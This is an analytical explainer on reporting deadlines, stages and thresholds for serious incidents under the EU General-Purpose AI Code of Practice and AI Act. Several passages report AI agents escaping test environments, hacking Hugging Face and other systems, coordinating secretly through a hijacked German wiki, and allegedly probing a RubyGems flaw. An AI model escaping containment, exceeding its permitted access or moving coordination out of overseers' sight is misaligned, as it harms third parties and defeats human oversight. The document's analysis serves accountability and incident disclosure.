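# Deadlines and staged reports for serious incidents under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

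## What the Code is and whom its incident duty binds

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop broadly capable AI models. It sets out specific steps for meeting the general duties that the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places on those companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, provides the text in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

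Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter covers serious incidents, meaning deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and certain other grave harms listed in the EU AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives a company that has signed it (a "Signatory") two to 15 days to send a first report after learning that its model was involved in such an incident. Updates and a final report follow. The reports go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and, where applicable, to national authorities.

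### Which models, and which companies

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other products. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for such models gives an indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps computers carry out during training) for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that much computation. There are exceptions both above and below the threshold.

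The incident duty applies to a much smaller group, the general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (here, systemic-risk models). Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and their failures could spread widely across the EU market. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts.

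A company whose model has crossed or will cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue in the same notification that the model does not belong in the class. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The incident duty applies while the Commission decides, so a company with a pending objection should keep incident records.

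The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, wherever the company is located. Placing on the market covers access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and integration into an application. It can also cover purely internal use if that use is essential to a service the company sells to others. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is rare. Most firms that build products on another company's model therefore owe no reports under this duty, although other parts of the AI Act may require them to report.

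The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not when the model carries systemic risk. A company that lets anyone download such a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) must therefore report incidents involving copies that run on other people's machines, where it may have no logs.

### The duty in the Act

The legal basis for the incident duty is Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This is one of four extra duties for these providers, who must also evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

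"Without undue delay" is the only timing rule in that sentence. Article 55 does not set a number of days, define when the clock starts, list what counts as relevant information or provide for reporting in stages. A provider that reports a death after nine days and one that reports it after thirty could both argue that they had a reason for the delay. The Commission could disagree, but it would have to base its case on the circumstances.

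Commitment 9 fills most of these gaps. It sets four deadlines for the initial report, nine items that the reports must eventually cover, an interval for updates, a deadline for the final report and a minimum period for keeping the records. Signatories also commit to tracking relevant information before any incident occurs, because they recognise that evidence is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company learns what happened. They commit to giving this work resources in proportion to the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement. Smaller companies may get simplified terms, including exemption from some reporting commitments.

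Samwald and colleagues wrote in a recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which should matter to any company lawyer who has to approve a filing. The recital records a shared understanding of what a report means. It does not grant immunity, and the Commission can still investigate based on what it reads in a report.

### What a signature changes

Signing the Code has little formal effect. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page updated on 20 July 2026, the Code neither creates nor extends obligations, but helps providers meet duties that the Act already imposes. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting from July 2024, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and the member states. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that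 the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Even under an adequate code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code's opening objectives acknowledge. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission) is published. Unlike compliance with such a standard, adherence to the Code brings no legal presumption of conformity. A Signatory that files every report on time could therefore still, in principle, be in breach of Article 55, for instance because two days was too long in the circumstances. A Signatory that files on day seven when the Code allowed five has departed from its commitment, but the Commission would still need to find undue delay before it could fine the company for late reporting.

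The practical benefits of signing are larger. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission undertakes to focus its enforcement on whether Signatories adhere to the Code and to give them "increased trust". In practice, Signatories are therefore judged against the day counts in Commitment 9, whatever the formal status of those deadlines. Providers can sign or withdraw at any time. They can also leave out a chapter, but they then lose the benefit for that chapter. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the present deadlines could change, and Signatories would have to sign any updated version again.

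A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duty under Article 55 and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting it. The Commission expects such a provider to report its measures and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It also warns of more requests for information and for access to models, because it will know less about how the company works. For incident reporting, a gap analysis would compare the company's own deadlines with the Code's two, five, 10 and 15 days, and the company would have to justify any slower ones. The Code's deadlines therefore probably affect providers that have not signed it.

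As of September 2026, the official list of Signatories had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. The European Commission listed 28 names in April, but none of the eight that have since left the list develops leading models. Meta is on neither list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls Meta the most prominent company not to have signed.

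Commitment 9 applies to fewer companies than the length of the list suggests. Only a small number of companies have systemic-risk models, and many of the 21 sell smaller or more specialised ones. A provider without a systemic-risk model may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models it will cover under the chapter. Still, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the providers subject to the systemic-risk duties have signed.

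### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat Signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including with fines. Under *Article 111*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until then, the same company may owe reports on a new model but not on an old one, so it has good reason to record exactly which model version an incident involved.

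The AI Office is part of the Commission, and the Act treats references to one as references to the other, so the body that receives incident reports can also punish a failure to report. It can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. For evaluations, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. If the AI Office doubts a provider's account of an incident, it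 can therefore test the model, at least where the provider still has the version concerned.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Under *Article 101*, the provision on fines, the infringement must be intentional or negligent, and the Commission must take into account commitments that the provider made under a code of practice. Before it decides, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

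The consolidated text of July 2026 sets the same 3% ceiling on fines for companies that ignore requests for information or refuse access to a model as for every other infringement. Christoph's account differs, giving a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for these two failures. Under the law, an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal question about an incident can therefore draw as large a fine as failing to report the incident.

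It is unclear how hard the AI Office will press providers. It describes technical compliance dialogues, which are informal exchanges with a provider's staff, as its first tool of choice. Christoph judged in May 2026 that the unit for systemic-risk models was small for its task, and cited a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. However, someone else may report an incident that a provider does not disclose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) records that, when enforcement began, the AI Office had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build on general-purpose models.

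The first test of these powers concerns events during development. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

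It is disputed whether the Act covers such events. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and legal experts have doubted that the Commission has authority over incidents in testing. People familiar with the matter say the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Under the Code, Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which, according to the chapter's recitals, includes development before release. A Signatory may therefore have promised to report an incident that the Act, read narrowly, does not require anyone to report.

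### The reporting calendar

The table gives the whole sequence under Commitment 9. All periods are maximum times except the last, which is a minimum.

| Step | Time limit | Counted from | What the Signatory files or keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Points 1 to 7 of Measure 9.2 (dates, harm, chain of events, model, evidence of its involvement, response, recommendations to authorities) |
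| Initial report: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Points 1 to 7 |
| Initial report: death of a person | 10 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Points 1 to 7 |
| Initial report: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Points 1 to 7 |
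| Intermediate reports, while the incident remains unresolved | At least every four weeks | The initial report | Updates, and further information as it becomes available |
| Final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident | All nine points, including the root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring |
| Retention of records | At least five years | Date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later | All relevant information gathered under Commitment 9 |

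## Deciding whether an event must be reported

Before working out a deadline, a provider has to decide whether the event is a serious incident. That depends on whether it caused a harm listed in the AI Act, whether a cybersecurity breach counts without such a harm, whether the harm happened or only nearly happened, and whether the model was on the EU market. The Code gives little guidance on these points. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open, and lawyers disagree about cybersecurity breaches and unreleased models.

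### The harms that Article 3(49) lists

Article 3(49) of the AI Act counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a "serious and irreversible" disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
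- (d) serious harm to the environment or to property.

The Code adopts this definition. The glossary at the end of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading of the same term in the chapter.

The fullest official explanation of the definition is in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. Article 73 sets out the parallel reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment or credit scoring. The Commission wrote the draft for those systems and says it does not cover general-purpose models. The consultation on the draft ran from September to 7 November 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Because both duties use the same definition, the draft is still the best available indication of how the AI Office might interpret it.

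The Act does not define "incident". The Commission takes it to mean an unplanned deviation in performance, such as a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, temporary downtime or unexpected behaviour. A widely used model probably produces such deviations every day, so whether a provider must report one depends almost entirely on the next step, which is to determine what harm followed.

The Commission took its examples of serious harm to health from EU guidance on medical devices. Serious harm can be a life-threatening illness or injury, a temporary or permanent impairment of a body function, a hospital stay, or treatment that prevents a life-threatening condition or an impairment. A psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant activities of daily life. The Code also covers both mental and physical harm, which matters to a company whose chatbot talks to people in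 distress.

Critical infrastructure is whatever is needed to provide an essential service. A disruption to it must be both serious and irreversible to qualify, which excludes most outages. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage include contaminated soil, unrecoverable patient records, and the loss of specialised equipment that cannot readily be replaced or of a power substation that would take years to rebuild. A power cut that engineers repair overnight would not qualify on this ground, however many homes lost power, although a resulting death would qualify under (a). If the provider cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still expects an initial report.

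Point (c), on fundamental rights, lacks the word "serious". Read literally, it would make a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant reportable. The Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights on a large scale. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that call for no action. That is a sensible policy, but the legislators used "serious" in the other three points and left it out of this one, so a court might apply (c) literally.

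The Commission considers property damage serious when the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. It expects the repair to cost more than 5% of the purchase price, but the cost is not decisive. It also considers the property's cultural value, the effect on people's livelihoods and whether the owner can restore it. These criteria suit a wrecked machine better than a hacked server, which the owner can often rebuild from a backup. For environmental damage, the draft refers to existing EU law on environmental crime, which considers the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

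In its reply to the consultation, BSA (2025), the software industry's trade association, asked for narrower reporting criteria that focus on serious harms, such as those that materially affect people's health or safety.

### Direct and indirect causes

Under the Commission's but-for test, an incident caused a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the incident. The Commission also counts indirect causation, where a person's decision comes between the incident and the harm. For example, a physician relies on an AI system's misreading of a medical image and the patient gets the wrong treatment, or a lender refuses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked the customer as unreliable.

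This reasoning needs some adjustment for general-purpose models, because Article 3(49) concerns an incident of an AI *system*, while the duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a *model*, which is only a component of a system. The Code addresses this by requiring a Signatory to report if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". For example, if a company builds recruitment software on a Signatory's model and the software screens out applicants by ethnicity, the software maker could have to report to a national authority under Article 73, and the Signatory could have to report to the AI Office.

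The draft also treats a system as having caused harm only if people used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit matters for a maker of recruitment software, but it excludes little for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. The Code already requires Signatories to assess the risk that someone will use their models for large-scale cyberattacks or to build biological or chemical weapons, so they could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable afterwards.

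### Cybersecurity breaches

Measure 9.3 of the Code sets a separate five-day deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", even though Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity. The category includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration (theft or escape) of model weights.

On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline only speeds up reports that the Act already requires. A breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the listed harms, and the Signatory then has five days instead of, say, the 15 it would have for ordinary damage to property. The glossary supports this reading because it gives the Act's definition precedence over the chapter's own text. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the definition arguably does not cover the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. Nobody died or was hurt, and the attack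 disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property.

On the broad reading, a serious breach is itself an incident. Fischer and Presta report that the Commission has taken this view in its non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but says it will base its enforcement on its own interpretation in the meantime. A provider that prefers the narrow reading should therefore expect to argue for it in court.

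The choice of reading matters when model weights are stolen. A thief who copies the weights leaves the provider's own copy intact, so the property still serves its purpose and nobody has yet been hurt. On the narrow reading, the provider would not have to report the theft until someone used the stolen copy to do damage, when a warning would be of little use. The Code's drafters named exfiltration as an example of what a Signatory must report within five days, and they are unlikely to have meant only thefts that had already killed someone or destroyed property. The broad reading of the Code is therefore more convincing. But a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to a statutory definition, so a provider that has not signed has a stronger case for the narrow reading.

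A Signatory has less room to stay silent about a serious breach, because the Commission has undertaken to judge Signatories by their adherence to the Code. A Signatory that did not report would risk the Court of Justice following the Measure rather than the glossary. It remains unclear how severe a breach must be, since the Code does not define "serious" here. US state laws on frontier AI are similarly unclear. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it is unclear whether those laws cover the Hugging Face breach.

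### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A near miss does not itself require a report. Reports on serious incidents include near misses only under point 9 of Measure 9.2, which covers patterns from the Signatory's monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on near misses. The initial report contains only points 1 to 7, so the Signatory provides this information in the final report, or in an intermediate report if the information is available earlier. If no serious incident follows, Commitment 9 does not require the Signatory to tell the AI Office about the near miss.

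Point 9 is also limited to "post-market monitoring", which the Code defines as the period from a model's placing on the market until its retirement, so it doesn't cover a failure in a test before release. The Signatory would have to mention such a failure only if it helped to explain a later incident, for instance in the root cause analysis.

Arnold and Llerena criticise similar thresholds in US state law. They argue that if companies report only after massive harm, governments learn little that they would not have found out anyway. They would require companies to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, even if no harm followed.

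Whether a cybersecurity event is a near miss or a serious incident depends on how the provider reads "serious incident." Suppose a model breaks into a company's network and engineers shut it out before it copies or alters anything. The provider need not report this if only the listed harms count, but if a serious breach counts by itself, it may have five days to file. A provider that decides not to file would benefit from recording which reading it applied, and why, while the facts are fresh.

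### Unreleased models

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. Much of the danger now arises during the exempt period. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that companies by definition run their most demanding capability tests before release. Arnold and Llerena write that, in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity.

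Küsters, of the think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) applies, and Article 55 binds only providers of models that are on the market. He asks the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance on Article 55, how companies should report serious incidents that occur in pre-release tests.

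Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) raises a similar doubt. Besides citing the exclusion of research models, it argues that a company becomes a provider under the Act only when it first makes a model available in the EU, so an unreleased model has no provider who must report. This second argument is harder to answer because it does not rely on Article 2(8), so the exception for real-world testing cannot defeat it.

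By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act did make the Hugging Face breach reportable, though they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. Andrš (2026) argues more generally in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

One argument for that conclusion depends on the meaning of "placing on the market". The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might qualify, and that it would assess each incident case by case. This fits the Commission's position that internal use counts if a service to customers depends on it. The argument is less convincing for a test that supplies nothing to anyone, so a company that uses an unreleased model to write code for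 its commercial products is more exposed to this argument than one that only examines the model.

The other route is the exception for real-world testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment and acts in the real world. But nobody at the company meant to test the model there. The Act does not specify whether an escape turns an internal test into a real-world one, and its drafters may not have considered the possibility.

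The Code's glossary treats many versions of a model as one model, including the most advanced versions and those with few or no safeguards. If an incident involves an unreleased version of a model already on sale, the Signatory will therefore struggle to argue that it is a separate research model. An entirely new model is easier to exclude, because the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the Act's definition, with its exclusion for research, takes priority. Even the Signatories' commitment to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" is open to dispute for such a model.

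Official guidance has not settled the argument. Before enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office published answers to common questions about general-purpose models, including questions about serious incident reporting, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported. But in September the Commission still told MLex it would make a case-by-case assessment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks legislators need to update the Act if the exemption does cover models that escape from tests.

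On the text alone, the doubters have the better case when no customer has ever used any version of the model. But a company that relies on that case takes a risk, because the Commission can investigate and has said only that it might disagree. Filing a report is less risky, since under the Code it is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI could have made the doubters' argument but reported the Hugging Face breach.

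### The German wiki

An event that came to light in September 2026 is a test case for all of these criteria. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had found it in the spring and used it for two months to leave messages for one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts, while other accounts report about 18,000. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, the day after the report appeared. By then, Reuters had reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

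The hijacking of the German wiki fits none of the harms in Article 3(49). Nobody was hurt, a dormant hobby site is not critical infrastructure, and nobody has pointed to an infringement of fundamental rights. Harm to property comes closest, but a site that hardly anyone had edited for ten years lost little of its usefulness, and a rule of thumb based on 5% of the purchase price cannot be applied to a free wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable damage.

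It is more debatable whether the wiki incident was a serious cybersecurity breach. MLex called it a hacking incident. OpenAI classed it as misalignment, meaning that a model acted in ways its developers did not intend, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face incident under an ordinary security response plan. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction and finds that the incident fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. Wikis are meant to be written to, so filling one with posts is very different from breaking into a server. The strongest reason for concern is that agents had found a place outside OpenAI's systems where they could coordinate. That concern is about what might have happened, so the episode was at most a near miss. As for the market test, neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether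 the agents ran on a released model.

Applied strictly, the tests therefore give OpenAI no clear duty to report, but it may have done so anyway. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed OpenAI had filed an incident report on the wiki but would not say when. PYMNTS, also citing Reuters, reports him saying that a report must explain in detail the measures a company intends to take. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. They may rest on the same Commission remarks, in which case one of the outlets misunderstood which incident Regnier meant. Without a filing date, outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

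Euractiv also describes a case that OpenAI did not formally report to the AI Office, according to a Commission spokesperson, although the office knew of it. Independent security researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. The inference is reasonable, but on OpenAI's account even a broad reading would not have required a report, so the dispute is also about what the agents did.

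OpenAI published its promised rules for such cases on 16 September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which examples the company will disclose, how the process works and what each report will include. OpenAI released six reports with it, on cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues within the company. OpenAI presents the six cases as "unexpected or concerning model behavior", which does not require any harm. On that wording, the threshold is far lower than the one in Article 3(49), and an episode like the wiki one would meet it. The framework is voluntary, and publishing a case under it does not replace a report to the AI Office if the same event is also a serious incident.

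## When the reporting clock starts

The deadlines of two, five, 10 or 15 days in Measure 9.3 all run from when Signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". If a user dies in March and the company first connects the death with its model in June, it has 10 days from that date in June. The rule makes sense for a company that often hears of harm late, through someone else's product. But outsiders can rarely see what the company knew and when, so it is hard for them to tell whether a report was on time.

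Providers of high-risk AI systems have a parallel duty, but under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* they count from the day they become aware of the serious incident itself. A company that sells recruitment software could therefore be well into its 15 days before the Signatory whose model it uses hears of the incident. The two wordings are easy to confuse. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises the Code's two-day deadline as running from "becoming aware" and the 15-day one from awareness of the model's involvement, although the Code uses the same wording for all four deadlines.

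### From the harm to an established link

Suppose a health app built on a Signatory's model recommends a wrong dose, and a user dies on Wednesday 3 February 2027. On 10 February a newspaper reports the death and names the app. On Friday 12 February someone on the Signatory's incident team reads the article, finds the app on the customer list and concludes that the model probably gave the advice. On 18 February the team confirms this from the logs.

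The initial report is due on Monday 22 February, ten days after the team formed its suspicion. Counting from the death would make it due on 13 February, the day after the company first knew anything. Counting from the confirmation in the logs would make it due on 28 February, which is too late because the Measure requires a report when Signatories "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. If the ten days began only with proof, a Signatory with only a suspicion would have to report but would have no deadline.

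Whether an incident is public does not affect when the reporting clock starts. If the hijacking of the German wiki had been a serious incident, the clock would have started when OpenAI's leadership learned of it, reportedly weeks before the public did.

The wording leaves a gap because a model can be involved in an incident without causing it. A company may learn that a man talked to its chatbot every day before his death, and only weeks later read the conversations and see that they may have contributed. Taken literally, the wording would start the clock at the first discovery, and the ten days could run out before the company had any reason to report. A more sensible reading is that the clock starts once the company knows of the involvement and reasonably suspects that it led to a listed harm. EU medical-device practice is similar. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, notes that a manufacturer's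 awareness date may change if later information makes an incident count as serious.

The Code gives no figure for "reasonable likelihood". The Commission's but-for test, which a probable link satisfies, suggests a threshold of more than 50%, but the word "suspect" suggests a lower one. A company that puts the chance of a link at one in three could argue either way, but it has little reason not to report, since it can file and record what it does not yet know.

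A Signatory will need dated notes to defend whichever reading of the start date it chooses. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of its detection and the "awareness date of reportability". A Signatory could record the same three dates and add the day it established the link between its model and the incident. The form also includes a disclaimer that filing it does not amount to concluding that the AI system caused the incident.

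### How certain the company must be

The Code's glossary does not define "aware". The closest official interpretation concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives organisations 72 hours to notify a personal data breach after becoming aware of it. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), an organisation is aware when it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data.

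When a customer, a journalist or an internal system raises an alarm, the Board allows the organisation a short investigation to check whether a breach has occurred, and the organisation does not count as aware while it checks. If a criminal demands a ransom, for example, the organisation becomes aware once it has examined its systems and confirmed the attack. If an employee loses an unencrypted USB key, the organisation is aware as soon as it notices the loss, even if it never finds out whether anyone read the data.

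The investigation should begin as soon as possible and, except in rare cases, end soon after the alert. The EDPB says that if an organisation is slow to act on an alert and the breach proves real, the delay could itself count as a failure to notify. The organisation also cannot use the investigation period to work out how bad the breach is. Wyrick Robbins, a US law firm, concludes from the EDPB's related guidelines that companies probably cannot gain time by finishing their risk assessment first.

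The GDPR duty to act on an alert carries over well to the Code, but the level of certainty the GDPR requires does not, because a Signatory must report on a reasonable suspicion. In the health app example, a company applying the GDPR test might say that it became aware on 18 February, when it read the logs. Under the Code, it became aware on the 12th. The team could still take a few hours to check whether the app was a customer and whether the newspaper's screenshots looked genuine, since an allegation alone is not a reasonable suspicion. But it must finish the log analysis within the reporting window.

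The deadline is hardest to meet for critical infrastructure incidents. Providers have two days to report them, compared with 72 hours under the GDPR, and the clock starts at a lower level of certainty.

The Board's reading does not bind the AI Office, which does not seem to have published its own. The Office discussed post-market monitoring with Signatories on 17 July 2026, but the summary in CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* does not mention awareness or deadlines.

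### Whose knowledge counts

Measure 9.3 refers to what "the Signatories" know, and a company knows things only through its staff. Suppose an analyst monitoring the model for abuse sees on Monday that a group of accounts has used it to destroy a water utility's control equipment. The analyst mentions this in a team chat, but the incident team doesn't hear of it until Friday. If the analyst's knowledge counts, the two-day report was due on Wednesday.

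Under EU guidance on medical devices, as summarised by Casus Consulting, a manufacturer is aware on the date when its first employee or representative receives information about a potentially serious incident. The rule is easy to apply, but it would be harsh on a company with hundreds of millions of users, because a support agent who reads an angry message may have the relevant information without being able to recognise it.

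The EDPB does not say whose knowledge counts. It advises organisations to direct all security-related events to someone responsible for assessing them, and to report breaches to the appropriate level of management. Under that approach, the company might not be aware until Friday, but it would have to explain the four-day delay.

For the Code, the best test is probably whether the person who had the facts could be expected to see what they meant. The analyst knew of both the damage and the model's part in it, and was employed to spot such things, so it would be hard to argue that the company was unaware. That argument is easier to make in the support agent's case, and easier still for an automated alert that nobody opened, although many unread alerts would suggest that the company lacked the processes it promised under Commitment 9.

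Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, several steps can come between a sign of an incident and a decision on whether to report it. Signs may come from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff assess whether the event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then investigate. They also analyse whether any law requires a report. OpenAI commits to reporting within the required deadlines but does not specify which step starts the clock. A company that started counting only after its lawyers had classified an event would give itself more time than the Code allows.

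The person who makes that decision may also have an interest in protecting a product. Under Measure 8.1, a Signatory can show that it has allocated responsibility properly by making executives who run research or product development responsible for systemic risk, including the response to serious incidents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does this. The Measure balances these executives with another who monitors risk management and has no such business role. That check works better if the second executive sees incoming signs of an incident directly rather than through the first.

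Under the GDPR, an organisation is in principle aware of a breach at its data processor (a contractor that handles data for it) once the processor reports it. A customer that builds on a Signatory's model does not even work for the Signatory, so what the customer knows should not count as the Signatory's knowledge until the customer reports it.

### The incentive not to look

Because the clock starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, companies have an incentive not to look for them. A company that never searches its logs and gives users no way to complain will seldom learn of an incident, so it will seldom miss a deadline. Filing a report can also look risky. The law firm act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whether the principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing will hold in practice.

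The Code addresses this mainly by requiring Signatories to look for incidents. Measure 9.1 commits them to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, downstream providers and other third parties to report incidents to the company or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels. In the health app case, the newspaper article was the kind of source the Signatory had committed to review.

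The Measure also refers to the longer list of monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, including anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use. Signatories need only "consider" these methods. For models that anyone can download, outside sources such as these may be the only way to learn of an incident.

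The Code does not specify how often a company must search for incidents, or in which countries or languages. Signatories have to tell third parties about reporting channels only "if available", which does not clearly oblige them to create any. Under Commitment 9, companies commit resources in proportion to the incident, which does little to fund the search for incidents that nobody has found yet. Measure 8.2 helps because it ties staff, money, computing power and access to information to the model's risks instead.

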